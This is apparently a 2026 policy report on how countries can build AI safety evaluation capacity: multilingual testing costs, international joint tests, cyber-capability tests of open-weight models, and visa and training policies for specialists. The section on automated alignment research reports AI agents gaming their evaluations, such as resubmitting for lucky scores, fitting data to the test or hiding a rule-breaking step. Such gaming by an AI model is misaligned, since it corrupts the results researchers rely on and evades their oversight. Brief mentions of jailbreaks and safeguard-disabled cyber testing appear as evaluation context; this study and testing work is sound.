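| Computing power | An ordinary computer and a paid connection to the model | 4 to 8 high-end GPUs for a medium-sized or large model, dozens for the largest | Mostly the developer's, plus secure systems and a budget for long tests |
| Legal authority | Usually none to run the test, but some power over the seller or user to act on it | None to run the test, and no way to recall the model | A voluntary agreement or a legal right of access |

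### Testing a product in local languages

Suppose a Kenyan regulator wants to know how often a bank's chatbot gives unsafe advice. Testers send it 400 prompts, and graders judge 40 of the answers unsafe, a failure rate of 10%. A different 400 prompts would have given a slightly different rate. The usual 95% margin of error, for a failure rate p and n prompts, is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400) ≈ 0.03

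The true rate is therefore probably between 7% and 13%. That may be precise enough to decide whether the bank should keep using the chatbot.

Comparing two languages takes more prompts, because both failure rates are uncertain. If the chatbot fails on 10% of English prompts and 15% of Swahili ones, the number of prompts needed in each language is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

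The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the languages don't differ. The 0.84 gives the testers an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. With only 400 prompts per language, that chance would fall to about 57%.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, so 680 rewordings of the same 20 questions would reveal much less. But testers usually need fewer prompts if they use the same ones in both languages and compare the answers pair by pair, because a question that is difficult in English tends to be difficult in Swahili too.

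Most of the cost is people's time. The following estimate assumes six minutes to translate and adapt a prompt, three minutes for another native speaker to check it, and three minutes to grade an answer, with two people grading each one.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Translating 680 prompts | 68 |
| Checking the translations | 34 |
| Grading 1,360 answers twice | 136 |
| Two weeks of an engineer's time | 80 |
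| Total | 318 |

The test would cost about $48,000 if everyone earned $150 an hour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers that rate in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, so it is much too high for most translators and graders.

The fee for using the model hardly matters. Dias cites HELM, a Stanford benchmark that sent 17.4 million queries to 30 models and cost $38,001 in fees for the closed ones. Even if the closed models received only a tenth of those queries, 1,360 queries at the same price would cost about $30.

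Dias puts India's initial budget for AI trust and safety at roughly $2 million. That would pay for about 40 such tests, even at $150 an hour, but each extra language adds 170 hours. Testing one product in English and all 22 of India's official languages would take about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work.

Translation alone can also miss the most important failures. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes a conference session where Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from maternal health. In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot could miss an emergency. A tester who translated English prompts word for word would probably never write the phrase that causes the problem.

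The English tests omit some harms. A widely used test of social bias covers race, religion and disability but not caste, so Indian evaluators had to rewrite it. They checked every question template, had people verify that each made sense in India, translated the templates into seven languages and devised new ways to score the answers. Dias also describes how Tattle, an Indian civil society group, brought together social workers, journalists and others to write roughly 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes.

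Emigration threatens this kind of testing less than it threatens frontier work. A nurse who can recognise dangerous advice in Swahili is essential to the test, but AI laboratories are unlikely to hire nurses for that skill. The engineer is more likely to leave, so a country would be wise to train at least two engineers.

### What joint tests have found

Governments already run tests like this together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It took its current name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement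 and evaluations driven forward*.

In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot test that focused mainly on method. It tested a model with both Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot, and members compared how differences in their approaches affected the results.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2025 test in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute compared two open-weight models' answers across ten languages, using up to 699 prompts in each. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Native speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable.

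A later test used AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or transferring money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. All the tools were simulated.

| | Chatbot test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or tasks per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
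| Average rate of acceptable results, better model | 85.1% | About 46% |
| Average rate of acceptable results, weaker model | 73.7% | About 23% |
| How often AI graders disagreed with people | Up to 18.9%, depending on language | 15% to 41%, depending on language and grader |

In the chatbot test, the models scored slightly lower in most languages than in English, but every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. Jailbreaks were the biggest weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreak prompts. Japanese and Korean have far more written material online than Swahili does, so a shortage of training text can't fully explain the failures.

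On privacy, both models were less safe in English than in their best other language, by about 8 points for one and 14 for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points, so a Kenyan buyer could gain more by choosing the right model than by waiting for developers to close the gap with English.

The agent results partly measure incompetence, so they are less alarming than they look. An agent could fail a harmless task because it used a tool incorrectly or refused to help, and agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Some of these failures came from translation errors or badly designed tools. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% also has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Agents did slightly better in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but only one of the two models did better in English.

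These figures are a weak guide to current products because the chatbot test is nearly two years old and the reported results of each test come from a single run. The figures are more useful as evidence about how to test.

The most important lesson is that AI graders can be much less reliable in some languages than in others. Having another AI model grade the answers would remove most of the work in the estimate above. But in the chatbot test, the AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones, compared with 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Errors that differ so much between languages could create a false five-point gap or hide a real one, and sending more prompts wouldn't fix this. Often the tested model opened with a warning and then gave harmful instructions anyway, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the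 warning.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guide for outside evaluators, recommends comparing automated grades with human judgement on a representative sample. A team could then use AI grades in languages where the two agree and pay people to grade responses in the others.

Countries can share test prompts, but one country's judgements of the answers may not apply in another. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, but its graders assessed the answers under Canadian law and from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test for illegal uses no longer did. Kenya and Tanzania could likewise share Swahili prompts, but each would need to check any that depended on its own law.

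### Who does this work outside the United States, Britain and the EU

Singapore's institute does far more than the country's size would suggest. It led both the chatbot test and the fraud and leakage part of the agent test, and the Singaporean AI Verify Foundation maintains Moonshot. In 2025, the foundation and Singapore's media regulator also tried to create a market for testing by pairing 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to Dias, the pilot showed that the acceptable error rate depends heavily on the use and is much lower in medicine than in customer service.

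A country can help evaluate AI systems without frontier expertise, as Kenya did. Its team assessed the Swahili results and wrote ten new fraud tasks, with simulated tools, for the agent test. Kenya can't yet test imported frontier models, as Orembo pointed out, but it can influence what an international test covers.

India also has an AI safety institute but doesn't belong to the network. In February 2026, India hosted the launch of the Global South AI Safety Research Network, which its founders also call the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders are civil society and research organisations, including Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and a responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries are unlikely to have their own institutes soon and that independent organisations could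 fill some of the gap.

The new network announced five projects for its first year:

- tests of how models perform in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- evaluation methods, with a focus on effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

Digital Watch covers only the launch, so these are plans rather than results. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, worried that several similar networks were starting at once and might compete instead of coordinating.

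The project on government purchasing may be the most useful, because it could give testers some authority. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A health ministry can create a penalty by refusing to buy a chatbot until it passes a test in the languages patients speak. The ministry can do this through an ordinary contract, without an AI law.

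Few companies in developing countries pay for testing voluntarily. One practitioner interviewed for the Partnership on AI said that those that do mostly have foreign clients and want to comply with foreign rules such as the EU AI Act. This demand helps testing firms survive, but it focuses them on what European regulators ask about.

Local laws can also make AI systems harder to evaluate. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, uses an expensive technique that leaves personal data on local devices, because Kenyan law and other countries' data rules prevent it from using simpler methods. Dias says that removing identifying details from the data could protect people equally well for a fraction of the cost. If so, changing the rules would add testing capacity without requiring more engineers.

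Funding remains very uneven. Dias compares India's $2 million and Brazil's $7 million with 2025 allocations of $65 million for Britain's institute, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for Canada's. Dias also lists $82 million for the American centre, which is hard to reconcile with The New York Times' figure of about $10 million for 2026. The Indian and Brazilian sums cover trust and safety generally, so the comparison is approximate.

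### Testing open-weight models for dangerous abilities

Criminals can download open-weight models too, and remove their safeguards, so a country has a direct interest in knowing what these models can do, even if it never expects to examine unreleased models.

Running the tests can be surprisingly cheap. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives prices for one attempt at its 32-step network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens:

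| Model | Approximate cost of one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 |

At those prices, ten attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $12. These are the developers' advertised prices for using the models over the internet, so a team could run many tests without owning GPUs. It would need to own or rent GPUs to retrain a model, study its internal workings or keep the test confidential. Dias reports that renting GPUs from Google costs between $500 and $64,000 a month.

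Building the test and understanding the result are harder. The British network has about 20 simulated machines and several vulnerabilities that specialists planted in a particular order. When a model gets stuck halfway, it may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep track of such a long task. The AI Security Institute says it can't tell which from its record of each model's progress.

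The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, covers a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has grown. For AI abilities in general, the institute cites outside data that put the gap at 4 to 8 months.

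If the gap stays at about six months, tests of open-weight models give a country a delayed but useful picture of the frontier. More importantly, they show what attackers can already do without anyone's permission. But the gap might change, and the institute warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the big improvements in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute also measured only cyber skills, so a country worried about biological weapons would need other evidence.

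Teams can sometimes test a model before it is available to download. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, before the Chinese model's planned release as a download at the end of the month. They presumably used its online service. If so, other countries with comparable specialists could have tested it at the same time.

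The network's guide can help a new team get started, but it covers only automated tests that already exist. It advises evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure, avoid tests on which every good model scores near the maximum, and check whether a model has seen the questions in training. It also explains how to adjust prompts so that a poor score reflects the model's limits rather than an unsuitable prompt. It doesn't explain how to build a test, interpret the results or look for ways past a model's safeguards.

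The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice that France's institute, INESIA, has published for teams with little time or money. INESIA suggests starting with the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change it. The team can then run a small test and do more only if the results are worrying. If learning that a model scores 60% on hacking tasks wouldn't help a country defend its hospitals, the country should perhaps spend the money on defending them instead.

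### Testing models before release

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A team testing the ordinary versions might have seen refusals and learned little about what the models could do.

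Few governments can demand this kind of access. The EU has the legal power but a small staff. Even the United States relies on companies' cooperation, because the testing framework the White House completed in August is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Dias warns that American tariff threats over the EU's rules could deter poorer countries from passing similar ones, especially if they depend on foreign aid.

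A country can save money by relying on another government's tests, but only if that government publishes the results. By November 2026, the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). Countries that expected to read its findings now have less information, however good its unpublished work may be.

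For most countries, a full pre-release testing programme would be a poor first investment. A team of six could cost several hundred thousand dollars a year and have no unreleased models to test. The same people could start examining open-weight models immediately, and the experience would make them more credible if a company or partner institute later offered access to unreleased ones. Judging by the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI, even a small team can be useful once it has that access.

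### Whether AI agents can replace scarce specialists

AI agents can already do some alignment research cheaply. Chen and colleagues asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten well-defined failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open-weight models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and used the score to plan the next attempt.

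The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and usually worked on larger models too. The study also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. People submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method did better than the best human one, taking about six hours on average to get ahead.

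The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of those attempts would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine.

The agents are still cheap. Each costs about $4 an hour, so five working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding GPUs. The same money would pay an experienced researcher at $150 an hour for less than a day. A university in Nairobi with a few good GPUs could afford to try this on a model that local companies use.

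But the agents needed good tests to work towards. When they tried to improve their score on a single test, the resulting method didn't work well on others. A Kenyan team that wanted to reduce sycophancy in Swahili would therefore first have to write several different Swahili tests and check that they measured sycophancy. Agents could then do much of the experimental work, but people who understand the language and the harm would have to define success.

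Someone also has to watch for cheating by the AI agents. Monitoring caught it in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, while others built training data to imitate the test or hid a step that broke the rules. Another AI model did much of the checking, but a team that can't recognise these tricks wouldn't know whether the checker had missed any.

Agents are less reliable when no test can settle the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with so few pairs is about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than chance.

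Choosing which AI harms a country should test for requires similar judgement, plus local knowledge that the proposals in TASTE didn't call for. When an experienced evaluator emigrates, deciding what to test may therefore be the hardest part of her work to replace, even if agents take over most of the programming.

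## Policies that attract, return and share specialists

A government that is short of AI evaluators can admit them from abroad, bring back emigrants, make emigration harder, train and employ people at home, or share specialists with other countries. Economists have measured the effects of a few such policies on other professions. According to Batista and colleagues, the biggest gap in research on skilled emigration is what origin countries can usefully do about it.

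### Admitting people from abroad

Many foreigners who work for American AI companies have an H-1B visa. The US government generally caps these at 85,000 a year, with 20,000 reserved for people with advanced degrees from American institutions. Employers used to pay several thousand dollars in fees for each petition, but in September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 charge for certain new workers coming from abroad.

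By October 2026 the US government was not collecting the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas because two federal judges had blocked it (Ramesh, 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*). In June a judge in Boston ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News, 2026, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*), and an appeals court refused the government's request to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). In September a judge in Oakland found that the agencies had skipped the required rule-making procedures. The administration has nevertheless extended the fee until September 2027, so it could return if a higher court sides with the government. The administration has also introduced other limits on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*).

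A permanent fee may be harder to challenge on procedural grounds. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition subject to the cap. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026), universities and certain non-profit and government research organisations would not have to pay it because their petitions fall outside the cap. The department expects to raise about $8.8 billion a year from 85,000 petitions.

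That forecast depends on employers still filling the whole quota. If they do, the fee will change who comes to the United States rather than how many. It would add about 5% to the first-year cost of a researcher with a $2 million pay package, but about two thirds to the cost of an engineer who earns $150,000. Frontier laboratories could easily afford it, while a start-up that tests their models might have to stop hiring from abroad. The exemption could help universities and some non-profit evaluators compete for foreign recruits, though it wouldn't close the gap in pay.

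Nobody seems to have measured how the $100,000 charge affected AI research while it was in force. The charge can't explain much of the 80% fall in AI researchers and developers moving to the United States in 2025, because it began only in late September. The best evidence on H-1B visas is still Khanna and Morales's study of how changes in the cap affected computing in India.

The United States has restricted Chinese graduate students more directly. CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* describes a White House proclamation of May 2020 that denies visas to graduate students and researchers with links to Chinese organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. The ban covers anyone who has ever studied at such an organisation or received its funding, according to guidance from the University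 of Massachusetts (2020), which still described the rule as current in August 2024. A student can therefore lose her place because of the university she attended, regardless of what she worked on there.

CSET estimated, with low confidence, that the rule would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16% to 27% of the Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and technology. The PIE News cites a count of 1,964 refusals in 2021, which leaves out people who didn't apply because they expected a refusal. It also describes a doctoral student who visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return and had to continue her course remotely. The Carnegie Endowment considers the restrictions too broad for their purpose of stopping illicit technology transfers. The restrictions could also add to alignment capacity elsewhere, since a student who can't go to Berkeley may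 study the same problem in Beijing or London.

China has tried to attract foreign scientists with a new visa and large research grants. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes recruiting them as a national priority. The K visa, for young graduates in science and technology, opened in October 2025 and doesn't require an employer's sponsorship. Almost everyone in the NeurIPS 2025 sample who worked in China had also studied there, but the sample can't show the visa's effect because authors submitted their papers months before it existed. The response to the visa may be weak, since a visa can't by itself provide a job or colleagues who share a language.

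Britain, the EU and Canada rely more on money. In June 2025 the British government announced a £54 million fund to bring in 60 to 80 researchers, including members of their teams, or roughly £700,000 to £900,000 each. The European Commission promised €500 million over three years to make Europe more attractive to researchers, and Canada's 2025 budget set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000. It is too early to know how many people will move because of these spending plans. They cover many sciences, so alignment researchers would have to compete with cancer biologists and physicists for the money.

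### Bringing emigrants home

Some emigrants who accept a return incentive would have come home anyway. If half of those who accept a housing subsidy would have returned without it, each additional returnee costs twice the subsidy. The number of Chinese people returning with foreign training rose from about 5,000 in 1995 to 35,000 in 2006, but China's economy was growing very fast at the time, so incentives can explain only part of the increase.

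The best evidence on such incentives comes from differences between Chinese provinces. *The Brain Gain of Corporate Boards* (Giannetti, Liao and Yu, 2014) lists what the provinces offered their most distinguished expatriates: tax breaks, subsidised housing, grants, schooling for children, jobs for spouses, and tax-free imports of cars and computers. Guangdong began in 1999 and Beijing in 2000. Yunnan and Inner Mongolia, which were much poorer, followed in 2001, four years before Shanghai.

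Giannetti and colleagues used these dates to study 1,667 companies listed on the Chinese stock market. Most directors live in the province where their company has its headquarters, so a new incentive gave local companies more candidates with foreign experience. After a province introduced an incentive, its companies appointed more directors with foreign experience than similar companies elsewhere did. Companies that gained directors this way became more valuable, productive and profitable, and exported more. The timing of the incentives seems to have depended more on provincial leaders' careers than on local business prospects, so an unrelated boom is a less likely explanation for these gains.

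Most of the new directors were scientists, academics and others who already worked nearby and joined the boards as independent members, rather than leaving their jobs to run the companies. If alignment specialists behaved similarly, one returnee with a university post could also advise a ministry and a testing company. But the study measured company performance, and a director can improve a company's exports without anyone learning to do better research. Kahn and MacGarvie cite another researcher's doubts about how much scientists contributed to Chinese science after China's repatriation programmes brought them home.

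The benefits that Giannetti and colleagues found may not require long stays abroad. Of the records of directors with foreign education, 46% involved only short visits, short training courses or postdoctoral posts, so the benefits may come partly from people who never emigrated in the usual sense.

Cheaper incentives include Argentina's fund to help cover the moving costs of scientists who return permanently. A grant like this could help an evaluator who already has a job offer in Buenos Aires, but it can't create the job. Batista and colleagues note that returnees may struggle to find work if they have no experience in the local labour market, so even a well-qualified evaluator might need help with the job search as well as the move.

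The American Fulbright programme requires foreign participants to return home for two years, rather than paying them to return. This affects many people's plans, because most foreign students would otherwise stay. Of the foreign students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2002, 62% were still in the United States five years later, including 92% of those from China and 81% of those from India.

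The rule's main measured benefit was more citations at home in countries with weak science. This benefit grew with time since the fellows' doctorates, which suggests that it came from their being in those countries. But the comparison isn't a true experiment, and Kahn and MacGarvie, in *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, discuss signs that the selection of fellows is not random.

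The rule has drawbacks besides the lower output of fellows from poor countries. Some of Kahn and MacGarvie's estimates suggest that American scientists cited each of these fellows' articles about 36% less often, though the difference disappeared when they used other methods. Two years away could harm an evaluator's career more, because her knowledge of frontier models would go out of date. If her country has no evaluation jobs, she might spend the two years doing something else and then leave for good.

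### Making it harder to leave

A bonded scholarship pays for a student's education in return for several years of work in their home country. Singapore's Public Service Commission sends students to foreign universities on these terms, and they owe the government up to six years of service. Anyone who leaves early has to repay the cost with interest. There seems to be no good causal evidence on whether such bonds increase a country's skills, because the people who accept them probably differ from those who don't.

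A bond may also have the least effect on the people a government most wants to keep. Suppose a graduate who breaks the bond owes $300,000. An engineer who earns $60,000 a year would owe five years' pay and will probably stay. A researcher offered $2 million a year by a frontier laboratory could earn that amount in about eight weeks, or ask her new employer to pay it. Colombia's Colfuturo programme takes a gentler approach. It lends students money to study abroad and forgives part of the debt if they come back.

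Batista and colleagues advise governments not to restrict emigration, mainly because the chance to leave often leads more people to train. Restrictions would also cost the people they affect a lot of income. Top academic achievers from five countries earned $35,000 to $79,000 more a year after emigrating, an increase of 53% to 600%.

Their review also covers what happens when a route abroad closes. After Filipinas lost the opportunity to work in Japan as entertainers, average household income fell by 0.5% more in provinces that had depended heavily on this work than in other provinces, and child labour rose by 2.8% more. In Italy, companies with more workers available invested less in technology that would have raised productivity. Both cases suggest that keeping workers at home doesn't automatically benefit the economy, though neither is about highly skilled people.

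Restricting emigration may also fail to put specialists where they are needed. When Nigeria's government randomly assigned new doctors to rural communities, far fewer infants died there. Batista and colleagues conclude that these communities were short of doctors mainly because doctors preferred to work elsewhere in Nigeria, so preventing them from emigrating would have achieved little. Similarly, a law that kept evaluators in Kenya would not place one in the office that buys chatbots for Kenyan hospitals.

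The case against restricting emigration is less certain for alignment researchers than for nurses, because nobody has shown that foreign alignment jobs lead more people to train at home. A country with four alignment researchers could reasonably worry about losing two. But a ban on leaving would keep all four from working with unreleased models and give them good reason to resent their government. A short service bond tied to a properly funded evaluation job is much easier to defend than a ban.

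Countries that recruit can also show restraint. The World Health Organization lists 55 countries and calls for additional safeguards on recruiting health workers from them. No such list seems to exist for AI specialists, and one would be hard to enforce on companies that hire a few people at a time.

### Training and employing people at home

Training alone can be an expensive way to supply other countries with staff. In the long run, the number of specialists at work in a country is:

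specialists = people who start each year × average years they stay

If 10 people start each year and stay for an average of two years, the country will have 20 specialists. If secure jobs raise the average stay to five years, it will have 50. To reach 50 without those jobs, it would have to train 25 people a year, which may be impossible if it has only a few supervisors.

A university post keeps a specialist at work and produces new ones, because professors supervise students. The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, could support such posts because it funds teams around the world where they already are. Its average grant to a team is roughly £450,000, less than Britain's new fund plans to spend on moving one researcher. The institute has reported how much it awarded and to how many teams, but not how many of the researchers would have found other funding or left the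 field without a grant. It could find out by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a grant and those who narrowly got one. One likely problem is that the money runs out after a few years, just as the students begin to do useful work.

Fellowships are cheaper. A programme in Nairobi that matched MATS's stipend and computing budget would cost $27,000 per person for 12 weeks, before paying mentors and staff. Organisations such as the ILINA Program already work in Kenya. However, a good fellowship also helps foreign employers identify people to hire. If there are no local jobs afterwards, some of the best fellows will probably leave, and a programme that publishes only its alumni's achievements could count their departures as successes.

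A government can create work by paying local teams to test the AI products it buys. Singapore ran a similar pilot that paired organisations using AI with testing firms, although its purpose was to develop testing methods and a market for testing rather than to keep people in the country.

Product tests would create few specialist jobs. Comparing a chatbot's safety in English and Swahili takes about 318 hours, but only about 80 of those need an engineer. A ministry that ordered 30 such tests a year would pay for 2,400 hours of engineering, or about 1.3 full-time jobs at 1,800 hours a year each. The other 7,000 hours or so would go to translators and graders. A country that wants to keep a team of five engineers would also need contracts for harder tests, such as checking whether open-weight models can attack its hospitals.

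Long contracts would also help, because a firm that gets one test in March and another in November can't employ anyone in between. But a government that guarantees a firm several years of work gives it less reason to report bad news about a product the government has already chosen. Paying for the test from a regulator's budget instead of the purchasing ministry's would reduce this problem.

### Sharing people and tools

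A specialist on secondment works for another organisation for a limited period and then returns to her employer. The host gets experienced help, and she brings back what she learned. Britain and Canada are exploring such exchanges between their AI institutes but have not announced any results.

There is some evidence that people leave knowledge behind when they move. Kahn and MacGarvie cite a study of scientists who moved. Researchers in the new place began to cite their papers much more, while citations from the old place did not fall. If the same is true of evaluators, a team in Ottawa could still benefit from a London visitor's knowledge after she goes home. But citing a paper is much easier than repeating the work, so the effect on practical skills could be smaller.

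An institute that sends someone on a year's secondment loses a year of that person's work. A team of 100 can manage this, but a team of four can't. Security rules can also make the visit much less useful. For example, a foreigner on a one-year secondment to the British institute would leave before meeting the two-year residence requirement for some of its jobs.

Remote fellowships avoid visas and housing costs. Some MATS fellows already work remotely, and a remote fellow in Lagos could learn to design experiments on open-weight models. She would hear less of what experienced colleagues tell each other informally, and companies are unlikely to let her examine an unreleased model from home. Occasional visits to her mentor might make up for some of this.

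Shared software such as Britain's Inspect spreads more easily than people do, but nobody seems to have measured whether it has improved evaluations. A bug in it could also produce the same mistake in every country that uses it, so the international network's practice of comparing Inspect with Singapore's Moonshot is a sensible precaution.

### Pooling inspectors

Several governments want an international body to monitor AI safety. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has somewhat fewer than 300 inspectors from many countries, including some with almost no nuclear industry.

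The agency's statute makes competence and integrity the first considerations in recruitment, but it also calls for hiring on as wide a geographical basis as possible and keeping permanent staff to a minimum. Most staff have fixed-term contracts, normally for no more than seven years in total, so many take their experience home or to another employer. This brain circulation is intended, but it means the agency has to keep replacing people it has trained.

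New inspectors start with an introductory course that covers nuclear technology, the law and the agency's methods. They practise at nuclear sites that member states make available. The agency also runs a traineeship for young graduates from developing countries, some of whom later become inspectors or join their national authorities. Member states provide extra experts, equipment and money.

An AI inspectorate could copy much of this. Companies could provide older models for practice, and a Kenyan trainee could learn beside colleagues from Britain and Japan before returning to Nairobi. The British institute's best-paid specialists cost £167,000 a year each, including pensions. Twenty governments could fairly easily share the cost of 300 inspectors at that rate, about £50 million a year before computing and travel.

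Finding the 300 would be much harder. The 2025 count of organisations that work openly on AI safety included only 604 technical staff. That is an undercount, but an inspectorate of 300 would still take a large share of the field, including people now at national institutes and independent evaluators. The nuclear agency can recruit from power stations, regulators and research reactors around the world. An AI agency might have to start with 20 or 30 experienced people and train the rest over several years.

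The comparison with nuclear inspection also fails in three other ways:

- Nuclear inspectors mostly check countries without nuclear weapons, which have accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five countries that the treaty recognises as having them accept only limited, voluntary inspections. An AI inspectorate would have to work mainly in the United States and China, which develop most frontier models and can most easily refuse.
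- Nuclear material is physical. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and inspectors can weigh it, seal it and film it. Anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them without leaving less behind, and no single number shows how dangerous the model is.
- A nuclear plant can run for decades, so an inspector's training stays useful for years. An AI evaluator's experience can be out of date within months, and seven-year contracts would not keep it current unless companies continually gave her new models.

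Countries can also reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the most experienced nuclear inspectors, about a third of the core team working there. A government that disliked an AI inspectorate's findings could do the same, and the inspectorate would have few equally experienced people to send instead. Nuclear inspection still works in most countries because other countries treat a refusal as a warning.

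### Which schemes target alignment

Most of the policies with measured effects do not target alignment, and the schemes that do target it mainly report their spending or number of participants.

| Policy | Does it target alignment or evaluation? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B charge of $100,000 | No | None on the charge; good evidence that a higher visa cap increased computing skills in India |
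| US limits on Chinese graduate students | No | Rough estimates of how many people they exclude |
| China's K visa | No | Too early |
| Incentives in Chinese provinces | No | Measured gains in companies' performance |
| Fulbright return rule | No | More citations at home in countries with weak science |
| Singapore's bonded scholarships | No | No clear causal evidence |
| Alignment Project | Yes | Number and value of grants |
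| MATS fellowships | Yes | Surveys of alumni, without a comparison group |
| Inspect | Yes | Number of institutes that use it |
| International AI inspectorate | Yes | A proposal |

Governments could learn more from new schemes by introducing them in stages. If a funder offered evaluation posts in five countries this year and in five similar countries two years later, researchers could compare the two groups during those two years, much as Giannetti and colleagues compared Chinese provinces. Because each country has so few specialists, researchers could detect only a large effect.

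### Where the policies conflict

A policy that builds one country's alignment capacity can reduce another's. Suppose Britain creates a fast visa for AI evaluators, and its institute hires three of the four people who do this work in a smaller country. The British technical staff grows by about 3%, while the smaller country loses 75% of its team. The visa scheme would look successful to the British government and in any study that counted only arrivals in London.

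Short appointments make it harder to keep an institute staffed. An institute with 100 specialists who stay for an average of two years has to find 50 new ones every year. If they stayed for four years, it would need only 25. But short appointments also send experienced people back to other employers, and the effect on everyone else depends on where they go. If some join institutes abroad, for example, those countries benefit.

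American restrictions help some of the countries they target. A Chinese graduate who can't study in California may strengthen a university in Beijing, and an Indian engineer whose employer won't pay the H-1B fee may move to Toronto. The restrictions can also weaken checks on American companies, since evaluators in Berkeley recruit from the same immigrant workforce as the laboratories. A Chinese return incentive could also weaken these checks if it attracted someone who tests American models for an independent evaluator.

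Other policies conflict within a single country. A government that bonds its graduates to work at home can't easily send them to London for the experience it wants them to have. One that keeps unreleased models from foreigners for security reasons will find it harder to host visitors or join an inspectorate. Secondments could count towards a bond, and visitors could work on the developer's own equipment, but different ministries would have to agree on both.

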